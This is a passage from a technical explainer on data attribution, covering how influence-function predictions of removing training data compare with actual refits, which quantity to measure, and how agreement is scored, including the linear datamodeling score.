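# How accurately data-attribution methods predict the effect of refitting a model without some of its training data

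## What do attribution methods predict, and how does refitting test them?

*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines data attribution, a branch of machine learning, as measuring how much each piece of training data influences some behaviour of a model. Its uses range from choosing training data to tracing a generated statement back to its source. A typical model is a formula with adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers to fit a collection of examples, so a different collection would have led to different numbers and, to some degree, different outputs. Many attribution methods rank examples by importance and also predict how much a given output would change if certain examples had been missing from training. Anyone with enough computing time can check such a prediction by leaving those examples out and training the model again, which is called refitting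 or retraining.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, constructed a case that shows why someone might want to predict the effect of removing training data. They used the records of 20,000 diabetic patients, each described by 127 features, to train a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which left four children, three of them readmitted. The model trained on the altered records misclassified many of the children in the test set, a separate group of patients. Someone looking at one of these errors might want to know whether the model would still make it if the four children had not been in the training set.

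The model's learned weights did little to explain the error, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. An attribution method was much more helpful. For the prediction on one misclassified child, picked at random, it estimated that the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. This is strong evidence about where the error came from, but it is still an estimate. Finding out what the model would have predicted without those four children requires refitting it without them.

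### Loss, gradient and Hessian

The model's parameters, written together as $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. For each training example, a loss $\ell_i(\theta)$ measures how badly the model misses the right answer, for instance by half the squared difference between its output and the true value. The training loss is the sum of these losses over all the examples. Most practitioners also add a penalty that grows with the size of the parameters. This penalty, called regularisation, discourages extreme parameter values that fit the training set but little other data. Training searches for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the training loss plus the penalty.

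The gradient and the Hessian describe the training loss near that minimum. The gradient of a quantity is the list of its slopes, one per parameter, each measuring how fast the quantity rises as that parameter increases. At $\hat\theta$ the gradient of the whole sum is zero, though the gradients of the individual examples generally are not. Increasing a parameter would lower the loss on some examples and raise it on others, and at the minimum these effects cancel. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how fast the slopes change, and so how sharply the training loss curves. The less it curves, the further the minimum moves when an example with a given gradient is removed.

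### The actual effect and the predicted effect

Let $S$ be the set of examples to remove and $\hat\theta_{-S}$ the parameters after refitting on the rest. Let $f$ be whatever quantity is of interest: the model's output on a test example, its loss there, or its loss on the removed examples themselves. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, define the actual effect of the removal as

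$$f(\hat\theta_{-S}) - f(\hat\theta),$$

the refitted value minus the original one. Computing it takes a complete new training run for every choice of $S$.

The influence function avoids the new run by treating removal as the end of a gradual process. Suppose that every example in $S$ loses a fraction $t$ of its weight in the training loss. At $t=0$ nothing has changed, and at $t=1$ the examples are gone. In between, the best parameters $\hat\theta(t)$ minimise

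$$\sum_{i}\ell_i(\theta)\;-\;t\sum_{i\in S}\ell_i(\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Since $\hat\theta(t)$ is a minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero there for every $t$. Now increase $t$ slightly from zero. The gradient changes for two reasons: the examples in $S$ lose some of their pull, and the parameters move in response. The two changes have to cancel if the gradient is to stay at zero, which gives

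$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt}\Big|_{t=0} - g = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dt}\Big|_{t=0} = H^{-1}g.$$

Here $g=\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$ is the summed gradient of the examples being removed, and $H$ is the Hessian of the full training loss with its penalty, both taken at the original parameters. The chain rule turns this movement of the parameters into a movement of $f$, at the rate $\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} g$ per unit of $t$. The last step is an assumption, that the rate at the very start holds all the way to $t=1$. On that assumption the predicted effect is

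$$\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} g .$$

The prediction is therefore a linear extrapolation from an infinitesimal down-weighting to complete removal. It uses only quantities computed from the already trained model, so $H$ and $g$ stay fixed at their starting values, although both change as the examples lose weight and the parameters shift.

The derivation also assumes that the loss is smooth, that it has a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction, and that training has reached that minimum. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, meets these conditions when it has a penalty of the kind above. Neural networks mostly do not. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that influence functions agreed well with refits for logistic regression but poorly for neural networks.

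Differing sign conventions make papers confusing to compare. Statisticians usually define influence as the effect of adding weight to an example, and Koh and Liang do the same, so their formula begins with a minus sign. To get the effect of removal, they multiply by $-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The factor $1/n$ appears because they average the loss, whereas the expression above sums it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes the same sign change before giving its formula for removal. When the sign is set for removal, a positive effect means that $f$ increases when the examples are removed, so if $f$ is a test loss, removing them makes the model worse.

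### A model small enough to refit by hand

This example uses a model with ten features and a hundred training points, ten for each feature. Each of a feature's ten points has an input of 1 on that feature and 0 on the other nine, and the correct output is 1. The model multiplies each feature by its parameter and adds the results, so its output on any of these points is the parameter $\theta$ for that point's feature, and the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. Each parameter also adds a penalty of $\tfrac12\theta^2$.

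No training point involves more than one feature, so the fit splits into ten separate and identical problems. For each feature, training minimises

$$10\cdot\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2+\tfrac12\theta^2 .$$

Setting the slope $10(\theta-1)+\theta$ to zero gives $\theta=10/11$, about 0.909. The penalty keeps the parameter slightly below 1, the value that would fit the data perfectly. The second derivative is $10+1=11$, so the Hessian has 11 in each diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. The test point has every feature equal to 1, so the model's prediction for it, $f$, is the sum of the ten parameters, $100/11$, or about 9.091.

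Now remove one training point. Its gradient at the fitted value is $\theta-1=-1/11$. The test prediction rises by 1 for each unit of the parameter, so the predicted effect is

$$1\cdot\frac{1}{11}\cdot\left(-\frac{1}{11}\right)=-\frac{1}{121}\approx-0.00826 .$$

Refitting on the nine points left for that feature gives $\theta=9/10$, and the other nine parameters stay where they were. The actual effect is

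$$\frac{9}{10}-\frac{10}{11}=-\frac{1}{110}\approx-0.00909 .$$

The estimate has the right sign but is about 9 per cent too small, because it assumes that the parameter keeps falling at its initial rate. When a fraction $t$ of the point's weight has been removed, the best parameter is $(10-t)/(11-t)$, which falls at the rate $1/(11-t)^2$. This rate rises from 1/121 at the start to 1/100 at the end, because the data constrain the parameter less as the point loses weight.

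Welsch and Kuh worked out this discrepancy in *Linear Regression Diagnostics* (1977), forty years before Koh and Liang. They compared the derivative of a regression estimate with respect to one point's weight against the change from deleting the point. Deletion changes the estimate by $1/(1-h)$ times as much as the derivative predicts, where $h$, the point's leverage, measures how strongly the fit at that point depends on the point's own value. They also noted that a penalty of this type amounts to adding an artificial data point whose correct output is zero. Each parameter in the ten-feature model is therefore the average of ten ones and a zero, so each of the eleven values has leverage 1/11 and the factor is 11/10. Multiplying $-1/121$ by 11/10 gives exactly $-1/110$. With a hundred identical points per feature instead of ten, the shortfall would drop from 9 per cent to about 1 per cent.

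### From the jackknife to leave-one-out refits

The underlying idea came from work on the reliability of statistical estimates. The jackknife recomputes an estimate with each observation left out in turn, to see how much it varies. In a 1972 Bell Laboratories memorandum, Jaeckel replaced the full omission with an infinitesimal change in weight and called the result the infinitesimal jackknife. Hampel's influence curve followed in 1974. *Machine Learning Assessment* (2019) defines it as the change in an estimate when a small extra share of probability at a single point is mixed into a distribution, divided by the size of that share, as the share shrinks to zero. The statisticians' sign convention comes from Hampel's use of added weight.

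Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured a data point's influence by computing the estimate again without it and seeing how far the estimate moved. For ordinary linear regression, he showed that an exact formula gives the result of every such deletion from the single fit to the full data. This avoids running $n+1$ regressions for $n$ points, and it leaves no approximation to test. His worked example, which used employment figures for the sixteen years from 1947 to 1962, showed that poor fit is not a reliable guide to influence. Removing 1951 moved the estimates most, while removing 1956, the year with the largest studentized residual (the one that stood out most from the fitted model), hardly changed them.

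Outside linear regression there is generally no exact shortcut, so the infinitesimal version is useful as an approximation. Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, proposed it as a replacement for the many refits in cross-validation, which repeatedly leaves out some of the data and tests the model on what was left out. Inverting the Hessian takes the most computation but happens only once, and each further choice of weights then needs a single matrix-vector multiplication. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions on the loss and the data, the approximation error for removing any fixed number of examples shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. The approximation error for the ten-feature model shrinks in the same way.

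Koh and Liang brought the method to machine learning at a much larger scale. One of the classic statistical papers they cite used 24 data points and 10 parameters, while their main test used 55,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits and a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters. Even writing out the Hessian is burdensome at that size, so they never formed it. They solved for the inverse Hessian times the gradient of the loss on a test image, using only Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. The predicted effect of any training image on that test image is then a single inner product with the resulting vector.

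Then they checked the predictions against refits. They took a test image that the model had misclassified and picked the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects on its loss, positive or negative. They removed each training image individually, refitted the model, and recorded the change in test loss. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. A random approximation of the inverse Hessian that needed less compute also worked well, even when it sampled fewer images than the training set contained.

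Koh and Liang also tested cases where the derivation does not strictly hold. In one trial, they trained a small convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the MNIST data. After 500,000 training steps it had not reached a minimum, and its loss had negative curvature in some directions, so they added a constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make the inverse usable. For the 100 most influential images, predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Another trial used a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner. The plain method considerably overestimated the effects because the second derivative does not reflect how close an example is to the corner. When they used a slightly rounded loss in the influence calculation, the correlation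 rose to 0.95.

These results did much to make influence functions popular. Koh and Liang removed the images with the largest predicted effects, so their test could show that an image expected to matter did not, but it would miss any image with a tiny predicted effect and a large actual one. After each removal in the network trial, training resumed from the already trained parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting afresh. This should also have favored influence functions, as Bae and colleagues later argued, because their estimates are based on small movements around those parameters.

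### Why a sample of refits is enough

Refitting a model for every possible removal is almost always infeasible, and it would make prediction unnecessary. For the MNIST model, it would take 55,000 training runs to cover every single-example removal and about 1.5 billion to cover every pair. Even the ten-feature model, with only a hundred training points, has roughly $10^{30}$ subsets. Sindlinger and colleagues consider even one retraining per training example infeasible for large language models. Repeated refitting can be impractical for much smaller models too. Koh and colleagues left a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs out of their main accuracy experiments because repeatedly refitting a logistic regression on it took too much computation.

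*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats the trained model's output as a function of weights on the training examples, where 1 keeps an example and 0 leaves it out. Evaluating this function generally requires training the model again. An attribution method provides a second function that is quick to evaluate and should closely approximate the first. We can test how close the two functions are by comparing their values at enough well-chosen sets of weights.

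So the experimenter samples some of the possible removals, refits the model once for each, and compares the predicted effects with the actual ones. If the sample is random, its typical error estimates the typical error over all removals of the same kind. The precision of that estimate depends on the number of refits and hardly at all on the number of possible removals, so a few hundred refits can be enough even when the number of possible removals is astronomical. Ilyas and Engstrom test their own method this way, leaving out a different random 1 per cent of the training set each time. Each refitted model can also be used to measure the actual effect on any number of test examples.

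Testing a method on a sample of removals does not establish its accuracy on other kinds of removal. In the ten-feature model, removing any one of the hundred points has the same effect on the test prediction, so a single refit is enough to check all hundred single-point predictions. That refit does not show how accurate the method is when the ten points of one feature are removed together.

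## Should the comparison use test prediction, test loss or self-loss?

The definitions of actual and predicted effect do not specify the quantity $f$. An estimate can be close to the refit on one quantity and far from it on another, even when the same examples are removed. Koh and colleagues compared three quantities.

The test prediction is the model's raw output on one test example. For a linear model it is

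$$f(\theta)=\theta^\top x_{\text{test}},$$

where $x_{\text{test}}$ holds the example's features. In logistic regression this is the weighted sum before the model converts it to a probability. It suits questions about a particular output, such as whether the model would still rate a certain patient as likely to return to hospital. The true outcome plays no part in it.

The test loss, $f(\theta)=\ell(x_{\text{test}},y_{\text{test}};\theta)$, measures the model's error against the true value $y_{\text{test}}$. Someone who suspects that a batch of records is harming the model would use the test loss and check whether it drops when the model is refitted without them.

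Self-loss is the total loss on the removed examples themselves:

$$f(\theta)=\sum_{i\in S}\ell_i(\theta).$$

The change in self-loss measures how much worse the model does on the removed examples when it has not trained on them. This change is never negative. Refitting minimises the loss on the remaining data plus the penalty, so if it also lowered the loss on the removed examples, the new parameters would give a lower penalised loss on the full training set than $\hat\theta$. That is impossible because $\hat\theta$ minimises that loss.

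The change in self-loss is the refitted model's loss on the $k$ examples left out minus the original model's loss on the same examples. Leave-$k$-out cross-validation averages the refitted model's loss over all groups of size $k$, so the average change in self-loss is the cross-validation loss minus the training loss. In the ten-feature model, every point has a training loss of 0.00413 and a loss of 0.00500 when it alone is left out, so the change in self-loss is 0.00087 for each point.

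### Which predicted effects add up

The predicted effect on a test prediction or test loss is a sum over the removed examples:

$$\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S} \nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)=\sum_{i\in S}\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

Each training example therefore gets one score per test example, and the predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' scores. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, point out that this also makes it easy to search for influential groups. The $k$ examples with the highest scores form the group of size $k$ with the largest predicted effect. However, the actual effects of removing examples and refitting need not add up in this way.

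Self-loss does not work this way, because $f$ itself changes with the group. Its gradient is $g$, the summed gradient of the removed examples, so the predicted effect is the quadratic form

$$g^\top H^{-1}g .$$

For two examples with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, this expands to

$$g_1^\top H^{-1}g_1+g_2^\top H^{-1}g_2+2\,g_1^\top H^{-1}g_2 .$$

Adding the two individual self-loss predictions omits the last term, which arises because removing one example also changes the loss on the other. In the ten-feature model, the predicted self-loss effect of one point is $1/1331$. The last term is zero for two points from different features, so their joint prediction is $2/1331$. Two points from the same feature have a joint prediction of $4/1331$, twice the sum of their separate predictions. Koh and colleagues therefore had to solve a separate linear system with the Hessian for every group whose self-loss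 they predicted.

### Error from the curvature of the measured quantity

Suppose that the correct output for the test point in the ten-feature model is 10. The model predicts $100/11$, so its test loss is $\tfrac12(100/11-10)^2$, or about 0.413. Removing one training point has these effects:

| Quantity | Predicted effect | Actual effect | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prediction | −0.00826 | −0.00909 | 9.1% |
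| Test loss | 0.00751 | 0.00831 | 9.5% |
| Self-loss | 0.00075 | 0.00087 | 13.4% |

The shortfall in the first row comes entirely from the parameter, which moves further than the formula assumes. The other two rows contain a second error. An influence function treats $f$ as a straight line in the parameters, as well as treating the parameters as moving in a straight line. If the parameters change by $\Delta\theta$, the main part of what the straight line misses is

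$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top\,\nabla^2 f(\hat\theta)\,\Delta\theta ,$$

where $\nabla^2 f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. This is zero for the test prediction of a linear model. For one removed point it is also small for the test loss, about 0.00004 of the 0.00079 gap. But it grows with the square of the parameter change, so it matters much more for large groups.

Koh and colleagues found that influence functions usually underestimate the size of an effect, except for groups whose removal lowers the test loss. The curvature of the loss also explains this exception. The loss curves upwards, so the curvature term can only add to it. This adds to the underestimate when removal raises the loss, but offsets part of the decrease when removal lowers it, so the straight-line estimate can then be too large.

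Both cases appear in the ten-feature model if one point is removed from each feature. Every parameter falls to 0.9 and the test prediction falls to exactly 9. If the correct output is 10, the influence function predicts that test loss will increase by 0.075, which is the usual underestimate, as the actual increase is 0.087. If the correct output is 9, the original loss is only 0.0041 and refitting reduces it to zero. The influence function predicts a decrease of 0.0075, which is impossible because the loss cannot become negative.

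Koh and colleagues suggest using the influence function only to predict the new parameters, then evaluating $f$ itself at those parameters. In the last example this gives a predicted decrease of 0.0041, which matches the refit to two significant figures. This method takes more computation, and its predicted effects are no longer additive. For a linear model neither drawback matters much, since one can add up the predicted changes in the test prediction and put the total into the loss formula.

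In their experiments, the remedy improved the estimates for test loss but did little for self-loss, probably because it doesn't correct the error in the parameters. The formula uses a Hessian that still includes the removed examples, so it is least reliable in the directions those examples helped determine, and self-loss depends on those directions. For one removed point in the ten-feature model, the remedy raises the self-loss estimate only from 0.00075 to 0.00079. A Newton step, which uses the Hessian of the remaining data, gives the correct value of 0.00087. Koh and colleagues recommend Newton steps for leave-one-out cross-validation, where they take about as much computation as influence functions.

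### High-loss and typical test points

The curvature of the loss depends on the test point. Let $p$ be the probability that a logistic regression assigns to the correct class, and let $m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of that class. With two classes, $m$ is the test prediction, with its sign set so that higher is better. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which has slope $-(1-p)$ and second derivative $p(1-p)$. The ratio of the second derivative to the size of the slope is therefore $p$, which is near 0 for a badly misclassified example and near 1 for one that the model classifies correctly with confidence.

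The table below shows the effect of a removal that lowers $m$ by 1. The linear estimates use the exact change in $m$, so all of their error comes from curvature. The last two columns are for the probability of the correct class instead of the loss.

| $p$ before removal | Loss, linear estimate | Loss, actual | Probability, linear estimate | Probability, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.990 | +0.994 | −0.010 | −0.006 |
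| 0.50 | +0.500 | +0.620 | −0.250 | −0.231 |
| 0.99 | +0.010 | +0.017 | −0.010 | −0.017 |

Changes in loss are thus easiest to predict on the highest-loss test points, which are also a natural choice for debugging a model's errors. Koh and colleagues used the test point with the highest loss for their main results, then repeated the comparison on points near the median. Predicted and actual effects on the test prediction remained well correlated there, but the test-loss results showed more curvature. Class probability is close to linear in the log-odds around 0.5 and flattens towards 0 and 1, so large changes in the log-odds of a confident prediction barely change its probability.

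For a single test point in binary logistic regression, the estimates rank groups equally well whether the comparison uses test prediction or test loss. The loss always falls as $m$ rises, so its curvature distorts the sizes of the effects but not their order, and the predicted effect on the loss is a fixed multiple of the predicted effect on $m$.

### One test point or a sum over many

This equivalence generally does not hold when $f$ is a total over several test points. The predicted change in each point's loss is the predicted change in its $m$ multiplied by $-(1-p)$, so a point with $p=0.01$ has 99 times the weight of one with $p=0.99$. A method may therefore predict changes in total test loss well because it is accurate on the model's worst errors, even if it is inaccurate on typical outputs.

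Totals can also hide opposing effects. Koh and colleagues studied a dataset of sentences about chemicals and diseases whose training labels came from simple rules. Each rule could give only positive labels or only negative ones. Rules that gave positive labels improved the model on positive test examples and made it worse on negative ones, while rules that gave negative labels did the reverse. Adding the two effects would have obscured this, so they analysed positive and negative test examples separately.

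Rubinstein and Hopkins do measure totals, namely the summed probability of a target class and the summed test loss over a set that mixes high-loss test points with random ones. This mixture keeps the results from depending on a single unusual example, though the high-loss points still dominate the summed loss. They call their third quantity self-loss but describe it as "the loss on the training set including the removed samples". Taken literally, this differs from the self-loss described above. The gradient of the full training loss, including its penalty, is zero at $\hat\theta$, so an influence function would predict no change in that loss.

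### The log-odds margin for deep classifiers

A classifier with more than two classes has no single number $\theta^\top x_{\text{test}}$, so Koh and colleagues left the ten-class MNIST data out of their test-prediction results. Such a classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class and converts the logits to probabilities. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) considered several ways to reduce these outputs to one number. They rejected the simplest, whether the model classifies the example correctly, because it discards the model's confidence and because a yes-or-no outcome is a poor fit for the linear regression they used to predict outputs from the choice of training data. They chose a margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, which was the only continuous candidate that looked normally distributed across retrained models.

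Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, use a slightly different margin, the log-odds of the correct class:

$$f(\theta)=\log\frac{p(\theta)}{1-p(\theta)} .$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the correct class, however many classes there are. The usual classification loss, $-\log p$, then equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, as in binary logistic regression, so their method can treat a network near its trained parameters as a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. They argue that taking the loss itself as $f$ would linearise too much, because the loss is generally a highly non-linear function of the model's output. They also warn that no additive method can predict the chosen output well if it is not close to a linear function of which examples are in the training set. In one experiment, they also removed a saturating function before the last layer of a language model, which raised the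 agreement between predictions and refits.

Although the margin is easier to predict, accurate predictions of it may concern changes that no user would notice. A rise in the margin from 7 to 9, for example, changes the probability of the correct class by less than 0.001. Someone who wants to know whether a classification would flip still has to check whether the predicted margin crosses the decision boundary.

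The loss can also cause problems in the training gradients. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the gradient of the loss on a word, or part of one, is $1-p$ times the gradient of its negative log-odds, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. The loss gradient therefore almost vanishes when the model is confident of a word, even if that word states the fact they want to trace. Using log-odds for the training gradients changes the ranking of documents, because the model's confidence varies from word to word, whereas using them for the test gradient of a one-word answer only multiplies every score by the same constant. On a benchmark that traces facts to their source documents, log-odds gradients improved the results of refitting tests for all three methods they tried, by up to 4.9 times. This departs from the influence-function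 derivation, which requires the gradient of the loss the model was trained on.

Experiments still mix these quantities. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measure the log-odds margin for an image classifier and a sentence-pair classifier, but the negative loss on whole documents for GPT-2. Attribution accuracy could therefore differ between the classifiers and GPT-2 partly because the measured quantity differs. Vary et al. score each test example separately and average the scores, so opposite effects on different examples don't cancel as they can in a total.

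*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) records both the log-probability of the correct final answer to each query and the mean of that log-probability over 31 related queries. Queries answered by the same refitted model share one training run, so they do not count as independent refits. Adding test examples shows how widely the predictions hold across the model's outputs, but does not replace further refits.

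## How is agreement between predicted and actual effects scored?

Each group $j$ of removed training data has a predicted effect $p_j$ on the chosen quantity $f$ and an actual effect $a_j$, measured by refitting the model without that group. Papers usually summarize these pairs with one statistic, but the same pairs can score perfectly on one statistic and very poorly on another.

Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

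$$r=\frac{\sum_j(p_j-\bar p)(a_j-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_j(p_j-\bar p)^2\,\sum_j(a_j-\bar a)^2}},$$

where the bars mark averages. It equals 1 if every point lies on one rising line, however steep or shallow. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the effects, so it equals 1 whenever the predictions put the groups in the right order.

Other statistics respond to the size of the predictions. On a plot of predicted against actual effects, a best-fitting line with a slope of 1 means that the two grow in step. Mean absolute error is the average of $|p_j-a_j|$, in the units of $f$. The statistic

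$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_j(a_j-p_j)^2}{\sum_j(a_j-\bar a)^2}$$

measures the distance from the line $y=x$, on which every prediction equals its actual effect. It is 1 only if all the predictions are exact. It is 0 if they do no better than giving every group the average actual effect, and negative if they do worse. Regression software often reports a different $R^2$, which measures the distance from the best-fitting line and equals the square of Pearson's correlation.

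### When every prediction is a third of the actual effect

Suppose that a developer buys training data from five suppliers and wants to know how much the test loss would rise without each of them. An attribution method gets every answer wrong by the same factor:

| Supplier dropped | Predicted rise | Actual rise | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
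| D | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| E | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Spearman's and Pearson's correlations are both exactly 1, but the slope is 1/3 and the mean absolute error is 0.8, compared with an average actual rise of 1.2. The squared errors add up to 4.8 and the squared deviations from the average to 3.6, so $R^2$ against $y=x$ is $1-4.8/3.6$, or about −0.33. This score is harsh because it compares the predictions with the average actual rise, which nobody knows before refitting. A forecast of no change for any supplier would have had more than twice the squared error of these predictions.

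If the developer only wants to find the most important supplier, these predictions are as good as perfect ones. The same is true for deciding which batch of records to inspect first, or which document contributed most to a statement. But the developer may want to know which supplier can be dropped without causing a rise of more than 1.0. According to the predictions, any one of the five can be, but dropping D or E would actually exceed that limit. Forecasting a loss, or whether a classification will flip, also requires knowing the size of the effect.

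A few refits can sometimes supply the missing scale. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes refitted networks misclassify a given test image. They used their scores only to choose which images to remove. They refitted without the top-scoring 10, 20, 40 and so on, then interpolated between the measured margins to find where the margin reached zero. For a fifth of 300 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, removing fewer than 40 of the 50,000 training images was enough. With the best rival ranking, the same search needed more than 600.

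A correlation over all the groups can be misleading even when only the ranking matters. Swapping the method's predictions for A and B in the table would give a Spearman correlation of 0.9 and a Pearson correlation of 0.98. Swapping those for D and E instead would rank the wrong supplier as most important, but Spearman's correlation would still be 0.9. Pearson's would drop to 0.6 because it gives more weight to large effects.

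*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) raises another objection to Spearman's correlation, that it can mislead when the relationship between estimated and true changes in loss does not steadily rise or fall. The paper shows two quite different relationships that both score about 0.85. A scatter plot would reveal such a case. Koh and colleagues reported Spearman correlations but also drew a line of slope 1 on their plots, so readers can see when the predictions are too small.

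### The linear datamodeling score

The most common score for neural networks, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), developed from *Datamodels*. Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. For each test image, they then fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from ones and zeros marking which training images the network was trained on. Each training image's weight in the regression is its attribution score.

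They tested these weights on new random halves of the training data, refitting 100 networks on each half and averaging their margins. Predicted and actual margins had a Pearson correlation above 0.99. This correlation pools many test images, and some have a high margin whichever half the network trains on, so part of the correlation reflects differences between test images. The plots for three randomly chosen images also showed a strong linear relationship, which suggests pooling does not explain the whole result.

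Park and colleagues turned this kind of test into a score for any additive method in *TRAK* (2023), including methods that compute their scores from gradients without any regression. It works as follows:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets $K_1,\dots,K_M$ of the training set, all of the same size, for instance half of it.
2. Refit the model on each subset and record its output $F_q(K_j)$ on a test example $q$, preferably averaged over several training runs.
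3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores $\tau_i(q)$ of the examples it keeps.
4. Rank the $M$ outputs and the $M$ sums, and correlate the two sets of ranks.
5. Repeat for all $Q$ test examples, using the same refitted models, and average the correlations.

In symbols, with $\rho$ for Spearman's correlation,

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\frac1Q\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\rho\left(\Big(\sum_{i\in K_j}\tau_i(q)\Big)_{j=1}^{M},\ \big(F_q(K_j)\big)_{j=1}^{M}\right).$$

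Here $\tau_i(q)$ is the predicted effect of keeping training example $i$, which is minus the predicted effect of removing it. Comparing outputs gives the same score as comparing changes in output. For a given test example, the original output and the sum of all attribution scores are the same for every subset, so they don't affect the ranks. Computing each correlation within one test example also avoids the pooling problem.

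Software libraries now automate most of these steps. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides trained models with its benchmarks, because some metrics need hundreds or thousands of refits. Another library, quanda, uses 100 refitted models by default in its published benchmarks, according to its documentation page *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)*. Users can save those models' outputs once and reuse them for every attribution method, since the outputs do not depend on the method. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe a command that compares summed scores with the results of refitting. They used it with 400 refits of GPT-2, a small language model, and 50 test items.

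Sharing the refits reduces the computation needed to compare methods on a standard benchmark, but does not help someone with a new model or dataset. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) says that metrics that require refits take too much computation to use for tuning a method's settings in practice. Vary and colleagues found that training noise and a small number of subsets both bias the LDS, so doing fewer refits also affects the result.

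### Why leave-one-out correlation is harder to interpret

The older alternative is leave-one-out correlation, which *dattri* (Deng et al.) defines as the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing single examples. It tests the same single-example effect that an influence function estimates. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that leave-one-out is also one of the few influence measures that researchers can compute exactly in a feasible time, if the model is deterministic, such as a convex one.

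Two neural networks trained on identical data differ because of random choices during training, and that difference can easily exceed the effect of removing one example among tens of thousands. Training on random halves of the data gives a much stronger signal. If the effects of $n$ examples are additive, the outputs for random halves have a standard deviation about $\sqrt n/2$ times that of the single-example effects. For 50,000 examples the factor is about 112, while the noise from one training run stays roughly the same.

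For the *dattri* benchmark, Deng and colleagues compared nine attribution algorithms. On logistic regression, all nine did better than random on both leave-one-out correlation and the LDS. On neural networks, none did better than random on leave-one-out correlation, but six did on the LDS. A leave-one-out correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence against a method unless the experimenter has averaged out the training noise. Koh and Liang partly avoided this noise problem by testing only the images with the largest predicted effects.

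Redundant data causes a different problem, which averaging cannot fix. If two sources contain the same information, removing either one alone may change nothing. In one task in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, every leave-one-out effect was exactly zero for this reason, although removing both sources of a required fact would have ruined the answers. The correlation between predicted and actual effects is undefined when the actual effects don't vary.

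### Errors of scale

The LDS depends only on order, so the attribution method with five suppliers would get the same score if it underestimated every effect threefold. Replacing Spearman's correlation with Pearson's would not change this, as the table shows, and in practice the two are usually close. Vary and colleagues computed both versions of the LDS in 220 settings and found differences of at most about 0.02. Such small differences would be expected if summed scores and refitted outputs jointly follow a normal distribution, in which case a Pearson correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.48. Quirke and colleagues found slightly larger gaps for GPT-2, up to 0.431 against 0.387, but both correlations ranked their four methods the same way.

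A high correlation doesn't show that the predicted effects are the right size, even when the removals are deliberately chosen. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 CIFAR-10 images, chosen in five different ways, and obtained a Pearson correlation of 0.96 between predicted and actual effects. Dividing every prediction by three would not have changed that correlation. Readers who need to forecast the size of an effect can check the slope and the absolute error, or $R^2$ against $y=x$.

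Every subset in an LDS test leaves out the same number of examples, so the score also cannot show whether predicted effects grow at the right rate as more examples are removed. A good score at one subset size doesn't guarantee a good score at another. When Ilyas, Park and colleagues fitted their regressions on subsets of other sizes, the regressions for each size predicted the effects of some kinds of removal better and others worse.

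### Joint effects that no set of scores can express

An additive method assumes that an example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the training set. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* gives a small counterexample with four groups of training data, in which the model succeeds only if it is trained on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Of the six possible pairs of groups, four lead to success, while $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ lead to failure.

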